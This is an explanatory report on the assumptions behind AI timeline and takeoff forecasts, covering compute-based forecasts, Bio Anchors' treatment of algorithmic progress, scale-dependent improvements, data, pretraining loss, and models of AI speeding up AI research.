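Compute-based forecasts emerged when developers used nearly all their training compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks successfully. The two kinds of training have different effects, so total training compute is a poor guide to capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

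Reinforcement learning has sometimes improved models far more per operation than pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that OpenAI trained the reasoning abilities of o1 with less than a tenth of the compute it had used to pretrain GPT-4o. An outsider who added the two amounts of compute would have seen the total rise by less than 10% and missed most of the improvement.

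Compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, or at least 250-fold a year. Once it makes up most of total training compute, it can grow only about as fast as that total. A trend fitted to those years may therefore include a boost that developers cannot repeat. Time horizons still double about every 3.6 months, so if that boost has ended, something else has replaced it.

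A forecast based only on training compute leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. A model that reasons for longer or makes more attempts can complete harder tasks with the same training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a forecast based only on training compute is fitted to measured time horizons, it counts gains from longer reasoning or more attempts as gains from better algorithms.

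## Assumptions about algorithmic progress and data

Bio Anchors predicted AI spending and the price of computing fairly well, but its median forecast, in the early 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten traced most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch's factor of 3.0 is a 200% gain.

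### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Cotra made several estimates of the compute that human-level AI would require, called "anchors", and averaged them, giving more weight to those she found more plausible. For the anchors based on the human brain, the amount of training depended on how far ahead the AI had to plan, because feedback comes much less often on tasks that take a year than on tasks that take seconds. She therefore calculated separate requirements for short, medium and long planning horizons.

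The largest anchor was the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolutionary history, since evolution had produced human intelligence once. To estimate it, Cotra counted only nematode worms, which are so numerous that including other animals would barely change the total.

These anchors had little effect on the forecast date, though critics found them strange. According to Alexander, keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel each other out. He could not tell whether this was good design or luck.

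Cotra's final forecast gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as the typical forecaster expected by February 2026.

### The input Cotra researched least

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main components of her model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved about 1.7-fold a year.

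Two other sources gave similar rates. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. A colleague familiar with a 2013 survey of six kinds of algorithm told Cotra that the survey's results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed a slower rate, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but they could not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train human-level AI, because nobody had trained such a system. Such a system might also need separate advances in areas like vision and language. Progress of 30% a year means that the compute required halves every 32 months, twice as long as in the image study. Cotra expected many readers to disagree with this adjustment and wrote that some would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction.

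The earlier example of a gap of twelve orders of magnitude shows what each step cost. The early forecasters' 3.6-fold growth in effective compute implies that compute itself would grow 2.8-fold a year. With that held fixed, the wait depends on algorithmic progress as follows:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Origin of the figure | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Cotra's assumption | 21.6 years |
| 1.7× | Image classifiers, without her adjustment | 18.0 years |
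| 3.0× | Epoch's later figure | 13.1 years |

Cotra's adjustment lengthened the wait by 3.6 years, and relying on image classifiers added another 4.9. Errors in all the other growth rates together account for only 1.4 years, the difference between 13.1 years and the 11.7 years that Epoch's full set of figures gives.

Cotra stated her value for the rate of algorithmic progress, gave its source and her reasons for changing it, and provided tools for trying other values. She did not state her structural assumption that the same rate applies at every scale of training. She discussed differences between tasks, but only as a reason to expect slower progress.

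Because Cotra wrote the value down, critics could see which assumption to check, but they had little evidence to check it against. She knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and most of the research on language models came later. A careful reader in 2020 could have questioned her adjustment, which accounts for 3.6 years in this example, but would have needed new experiments to find the larger error.

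By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, a larger change than removing the adjustment would have produced. In January 2026 she again forecast slower growth in time horizons than occurred.

More fundamentally, Yudkowsky doubted that a yearly efficiency factor could represent algorithmic progress at all. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as extra effort could not have produced an aeroplane before people knew how to build one. He also argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. Alexander thinks no such new approach had appeared by early 2026. The closest was models that reason at length before they answer, which arrived in 2024, but he considers that change too small to explain Bio Anchors' error. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Bio Anchors predicted, but the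 faster progress came from existing methods.

### Why different measurements give different rates

Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

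Studies of language models have found faster progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training had become roughly 22,000 times as efficient in about a decade, with the compute required halving about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, cites efficiency gains of two- to sixfold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of sixfold. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%, so the researchers combined 38 of them into a single scale of capability covering 179 models. They then assumed that

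capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The number *k* is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* represents the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta had trained each generation with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

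exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6 a year

The answer depends heavily on which generation supplies *k*:

| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Algorithmic progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

With a lower *k*, compute improves a model less, so algorithms must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait in the Bio Anchors example is 10.4 years with fourfold algorithmic progress a year and 6.5 years with twentyfold. Five years after Cotra's report, researchers could reject her 30% as a central estimate, but they still could not estimate the rate of algorithmic progress to within a factor of two.

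The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues wrote that they lacked the data to test this.

### Improvements that depend on scale

A scale-dependent improvement is one whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the paper's invented numbers, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

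If developers adopt the design at the smaller scale and then increase compute tenfold a year, they reach the larger scale in five years. Over that time, the design's advantage grows 3.6-fold, or about 30% a year. Someone comparing each year's model with the older design would record this growth as algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved the algorithm since the first year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in real models. They started with a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and swapped its components for older ones to measure how much each had improved efficiency. Most had improved it by less than a factor of two. The gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design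 for language before 2017, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times.

The gap between the two designs widened as models got better. The LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a more demanding level of performance. The researchers extended the two curves to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more in larger runs, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

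Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 2023 compute levels. For a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain was perhaps 20-fold. Over eleven years, these gains average 2.1-fold a year at the large scale and 1.3-fold at the small scale. Cotra's 30% a year matches the rate for small language models, which may explain why her source was misleading. As methods improve, matching a 2012 model takes less compute, so a study that keeps the target performance fixed measures progress on smaller and smaller runs.

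The rate also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency rises 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer it doesn't rise at all, because the design saves a constant factor of two in their calculation. (Davidson's invented example has the benefit of the same design growing with scale, so even this depends on a disputed assumption.)

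These results rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the curves by 25%. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, credited the transformer with a much smaller share, about a fifth of all gains, but added that the true share could be larger if the transformer's main benefit was to make good use of more compute.

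Forecasters who multiply compute growth by a fixed rate of algorithmic progress assume that either could continue without the other. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress of threefold a year would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 25 years. But if half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from applying existing methods in larger runs, that half would stop too, and closing the gap would take 50 years.

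Recent models suggest that this dependence is weaker now than before 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, and Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Gundlach and colleagues' study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which could explain both cases.

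Davidson also thinks that AI companies' own estimates contain little of this bias, because the companies probably measure progress over months rather than decades. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the new methods on the old budget of 10²⁵. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The difference is modest, but Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, and companies would have to publish their own results to show how large it really is.

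### Data as part of algorithmic progress

All of these rates reflect progress on data as well as algorithms. Ho and colleagues count a model's training text as part of its recipe, so *b* rises when developers collect better text, just as it does when they design a better network. Most forecasting models do something similar. Eli Lifland said in August 2026 that the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would make his forecast slightly later, at least if AI-written text proved an unreliable substitute for human text.

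Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of algorithms and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's, and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by how well they predict that text, so Patel and Han tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

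At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a new text collection helped old and new model recipes by similar amounts. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collections drew on far more of the web, with classifiers picking out the most useful pages.

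Multiplied together, the gains come to 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data provided about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The combined rate is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate for leading models and lies between the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for small and large runs:

| Measurement | Scale | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | Enough to match a 2012 model | 1.7× |
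| Gundlach and colleagues, language models | 10¹⁶ operations | 1.3× |
| Patel and Han, models and data together | 10¹⁹ operations | 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language models | 10²² operations | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, many benchmarks | Leading models | 6× |

The studies cover different years and tasks, so scale isn't the only reason the rates differ.

If the same two-thirds applied to leading models, and data stopped improving, threefold algorithmic progress would drop to about 1.5-fold. The wait in the Bio Anchors example would rise from 11.7 years to 16.6. A forecaster who treats data as part of algorithmic progress cannot represent this possibility.

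But two-thirds is probably too high for leading models. xAI's Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and they give two reasons why data might matter less at that size. Small models have little capacity, so they gain more from carefully chosen text than large models, which can train on poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

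Patel and Han also point out that their method undervalues work on models. Much of that work made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing numerical failures and fitting the calculation into memory, but it saves little or no compute in a small run.

Other evidence on text quality is mixed. A 2024 study discussed by Gundlach and colleagues compared text datasets in training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. The researchers reported a tenfold efficiency gain for their own new dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

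### Forecasts that human text would run out

Data is harder to improve if there is no more to collect. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch forecast that developers would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

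The earlier deadline has passed without an obvious slowdown. OpenAI's models have improved much faster at predicting text in 2026 than in the years before. Developers also widely use synthetic data, meaning AI-generated text. Patel and Han did not test how well it replaces human text. They warn that if it is a poor substitute, the main source of pretraining gains will stall, though they know of no particular reason to expect this.

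Outsiders can't tell how close developers are to using up the stock of training text. Vladimir Nesov's revised guesses for Claude Opus 4 are 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. Those figures imply about 27 trillion tokens, a tenth of the estimated stock, which would leave developers room for years of growth. But Patel and Han write that leading models take in hundreds of trillions of tokens, in which case developers may have used most of the stock already.

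Even with a correct forecast of when training text will run out, predicting when AI progress will slow requires assuming that developers cannot make up for the missing text with synthetic data, better data selection or reinforcement learning. So far developers have kept improving their models, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each method has contributed.

### Why outsiders cannot yet separate the causes

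In November 2026, OpenAI released its own measurements of pretraining loss, which might have helped. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, and proposes that companies use this measure to set shared safety standards.

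Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Several causes could produce the same curve. Roughly,

fall in loss = *s* × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth from better data)

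where the growth rates are logarithmic and *s* is how far the loss falls for each unit of growth. The loss data give only the left-hand side. A tenfold rise in effective compute has the same effect on the loss whether OpenAI used ten times as many operations or used the same number with methods twice as efficient and data five times as good. The test sample makes data especially hard to rule out, because training on more code would lower the loss on code even if the model improved at nothing else.

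A forecaster needs to know the cause of progress because each cause implies a different forecast. Growth in compute can continue until chips or money run short, and growth from better data can continue until the data can't be improved further. If AI is now speeding up research on algorithms, progress could accelerate further.

In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, with plenty of unused compute available. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the change as the result of two years of research.

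On that account, the fair rate is an average over the two slow years and the nine fast months that followed:

(2 × 0.022 + 0.75 × 0.156) ÷ 2.75 = 0.059 a year

This is still 2.7 times the old rate but less than two-fifths of the new one. From the same data, a forecaster who extends the recent line would therefore expect 2.7 times as much improvement next year as one who accepts gw's account.

The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which affects the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

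Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period therefore came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining, and a forecast based on loss would have missed most of the improvement between 2023 and 2025. Kaplan, who published a similar curve for Anthropic in December, also stresses that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

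Developers could separate the causes of progress by experiment. Training a model with this year's methods on last year's compute budget, as Davidson suggests, removes the effect of larger runs. Also training it on last year's text, as Patel and Han did with small models, removes the effect of better data. Only the developers have the training methods, text and chips to do this with leading models.

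## Assumptions about AI speeding up AI research

A forecast with a fixed yearly rate of algorithmic progress leaves no room for AI to change how fast researchers work. Once AI helps with the research, the rate depends on how good AI already is, and the calculation becomes a loop:

1. AI does part of the research, so an AI company gets more done in a year.
2. The company finds better methods sooner, and the compute needed for a given capability falls faster.
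3. On the same chips, it can then train a more capable model or run more copies of the one it has.
4. That AI does a larger part of the research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each link in the loop between AI and AI research by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. It multiplies the elasticities together, so a low elasticity at any link lowers the product. If the product is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, and progress accelerates even if the company adds no chips or employees. Automating all the research doesn't guarantee this, because later improvements may be so much harder to find that progress slows anyway.

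### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's takeoff model was an early attempt to quantify this loop. It ranks every AI system by the effective compute needed to train it, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains. The model sets two points on this scale, AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy (weighted by economic value) and AI that could do all of them, and interpolates between them.

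Davidson's best guess of 10,000 for the gap was a compromise between conflicting evidence. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20% of people's tasks. Making a model three times larger and training it on three times as much data takes about ten times the compute, so the gap could be as small as tenfold. But AI has large advantages at some tasks, such as those that reward memorising or have easily checked answers, and might do 20% of all tasks long before the rest. Language models seemed likely to need about 10,000 times more training compute to solve some benchmarks than others, and Davidson expected tasks across the economy to vary even more than benchmarks.

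These two kinds of evidence rest on different structural assumptions. Like the model, the brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. The benchmark comparison suggests that AI improves very unevenly. If so, one number for effective compute can't determine which tasks an AI can do.

In the model, investment is one of two things that shorten the time it takes to cross the gap. AI that could do 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while companies were spending about $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research. Davidson therefore expected spending to rise steeply. In the fastest takeoffs, developers also move a larger fraction of the world's chips to training.

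The other is automation. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would be doing 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. If researchers moved their time to the remaining tasks, the factors would be 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67, so his are slightly higher. The speed-up grows as AI does more of the tasks. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

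Davidson also gave his own probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff measured as | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if full automation needs 10³¹ operations, not 10³⁶ | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |

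The second row gives the operations required with 2020 algorithms. A lower requirement would bring full automation sooner, when developers still have room to increase spending and use more of the world's chips. This assumption therefore affects the speed of takeoff as well as the arrival date. The first and third rows describe the same expected future. AI starts automating AI research before it starts automating the rest of the economy, so takeoff is longer when measured from that earlier point.

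### When progress accelerates on its own

Later models center on one quantity, the returns parameter *r*. Davidson defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's chips are fixed. Doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, so

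time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. Starting from a first doubling of six months, other values give these results:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 12 years |
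| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. With *r* at 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. The pace changes gradually as *r* crosses the threshold. At 1.25, progress accelerates gently, and at 0.8 a company would still make a thousandfold gain in 12 years.

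Researchers usually estimate *r* from past data:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The growth rates are logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. With the sixfold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, *r* would be 1.6. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, including gains from data and post-training, which would make *r* 2.1. His range of 2-fold to 50-fold gives an *r* between 0.6 and 3.6, so uncertainty about past algorithmic progress makes it unclear whether takeoff accelerates at all.

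AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether today's partial automation is enough to sustain the loop. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. About 15% more effective compute raises a model's score by one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point gain makes research productive enough to find another 15% of efficiency. If *r* is 1, research productivity must rise by 15% per point.

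Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026. Even if AI gave them no help at the start of that period, their estimate implies a productivity gain of only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

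The conclusion depends on threefold algorithmic progress. At sixfold, the threshold falls to about 9.4% per point, barely above their estimate of 9%. But they also think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would reduce that estimate. A company can progress twice as fast with AI's help, as METR estimated for Anthropic in autumn 2026, without passing the threshold. To pass it, the speed-up has to keep growing without more chips or staff.

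### Whether research labour can replace compute

The numerical example assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research on the same chips. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. How well extra labour makes up for a shortage of compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research depends equally on labour and compute, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute for experiments stays the same:

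| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

When σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, research effort has a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, it can at most double, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if better methods made further improvements easier to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

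Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to falling compute prices between 2014 and 2024. If compute is a good replacement for researchers, a company should buy much more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

Their first specification measures compute in operations and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace compute. The second measures compute in experiments about as large as the company's leading model and gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. The results differ because operations became much cheaper,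 while leading models grew so fast that experiments of that size became more expensive, even relative to wages.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second specification measures the number of experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so this assumption fixes the number in advance. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The one-third ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, which would make the ratio nine.

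The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1, though they call their alternative results qualitatively similar. The data are too poor for the paper to give much support to either optimists or pessimists about compute bottlenecks. The paper is more useful for identifying that the two sides disagree about whether AI researchers could learn enough from small experiments or would need large ones.

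Better data need not be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could also give randomly chosen teams extra AI labour or extra compute and compare their results.

People can be the bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research a company could do with unlimited effective compute if some tasks still needed people:

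maximum research = human labour ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and the formula holds only when σ is below 1. When σ is 0.5, automating 90% of tasks could increase research up to 100-fold, and automating 99% could increase it up to 10,000-fold. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit far more than automating the first ones, and a forecast that measures only the average share of automated work does not account for this.

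Some direct evidence also suggests that large amounts of AI labour are not equivalent to many researchers. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, whereas human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents' results came from a single run on one narrow problem, and METR published them in July 2026, before the current models came out.

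### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model treats coding and research judgement separately because compute limits them differently. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, while research judgement, called "research taste" in the model, determines how much the company learns from each one.

The first stage, in which AI automates coding, ends when the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Faster coding then helps less and less, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run.

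The second stage automates judgement. The authors assume that the best human researchers choose experiments about four times as valuable as those the median researcher chooses, and that AI moves up this range as it becomes more capable. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's assumed rate of improvement in AI's judgement was about 30% higher than Lifland's.

AI then does all the research, and in the third stage it may improve rapidly until it reaches superintelligence. Progress accelerates if AI's judgement improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so in this model it can speed up research even when labour can't replace compute. Whether a fast takeoff is possible with a fixed supply of chips therefore depends heavily on how fast AI's judgement improves, which researchers have only begun to measure. Halstead cites preliminary results in which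 Claude Opus 5 matched expert judgement, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

The early speed-up from AI was another poorly measured input. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that AI 2027 assumed AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. In comments on the new model's release, the AI Futures Project said it was eager for real data on this speed-up to compare with the model's predictions.

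The authors found two faults in the model's structure by August 2026:

- **Retraining time.** Their model had applied new methods as soon as AI discovered them, but a company first has to train a new model with those methods. Simulating the training runs made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.
- **Help already received.** The model had treated the current pace of progress as what people would achieve without AI. This underestimated the growth in effective compute behind recent trends, so the dates for automated coding were too early.

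*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had already devoted a section to the problem of retraining time in March 2025, nine months before the model came out. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if every generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. In the example with *r* at 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days, much less time than a typical training run.

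The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip research and chip production. Including it would make takeoff faster, and Halstead thinks it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. He corrects for this by hand, limiting the time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. In each simulation he randomly picks a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit. To allow for unknown steps that can't run in parallel, he also sets a minimum takeoff length of six months in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations.

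Phil Trammell has proposed a specific limit of this kind. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, he argues that companies may not be able to divide research among millions of AI researchers, coordinate them and recombine their work. He thinks models of an intelligence explosion are missing a parameter for this. Halstead's allowance covers such limits only roughly, and he chose its numbers by judgement rather than measurement. But publishing them lets readers see how far off he thinks the model is, and in which direction.

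### Scale-dependent improvements and the case for a fast takeoff

The estimates of *r* are also too high for a takeoff driven by software alone, because they come from years in which training runs grew quickly. Such a takeoff would happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, would contribute less than they did in the past.

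Davidson accepted this in November 2026 but argued that the error is probably small because AI companies seem to measure progress over short periods. In his hypothetical example, removing the effect of scale divides the gain by 1.33, from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold.

Comparisons over many years need a larger correction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare growing training runs with runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. This cuts *r* almost in half. If research inputs triple every year, the two corrections give:

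| Measured efficiency gain per year | *r*, uncorrected | *r*, Davidson's correction | *r*, long-run correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The method of measurement changes the answer only in the middle row. Threefold progress is too slow for an accelerating takeoff with either correction, and tenfold progress is fast enough with both, though only barely with the second. Davidson's argument is therefore sound if companies measure progress as he supposes and the true rate is well above threefold.

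Writers for Epoch AI are less confident that the effect is small. In a February 2026 article, Ho argues that earlier analyses made two opposing errors. They assumed algorithmic progress of only about threefold a year, which made an explosion look less likely, and they ignored scale-dependence, which made it look more likely. He can't tell which error matters more. He also considers the evidence for scale-dependence shaky, because it relies on extrapolating so far from small experiments.

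Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch, that the most valuable methods may be hard to discover because they can look useless in small experiments. His team tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together made training about 3.5 times as efficient, while he estimates that the transformer makes large runs 10 to 50 times as efficient. AI researchers who could run only small experiments might miss the next improvement like the transformer.

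Davidson had argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even as the world became able to run fewer experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent benefits. But this reply also weakens his own case, because a company whose compute stopped growing would keep those chips, and its AI researchers could continue running experiments of that size. They would lack only the larger experiments that might reveal methods nobody can test today.

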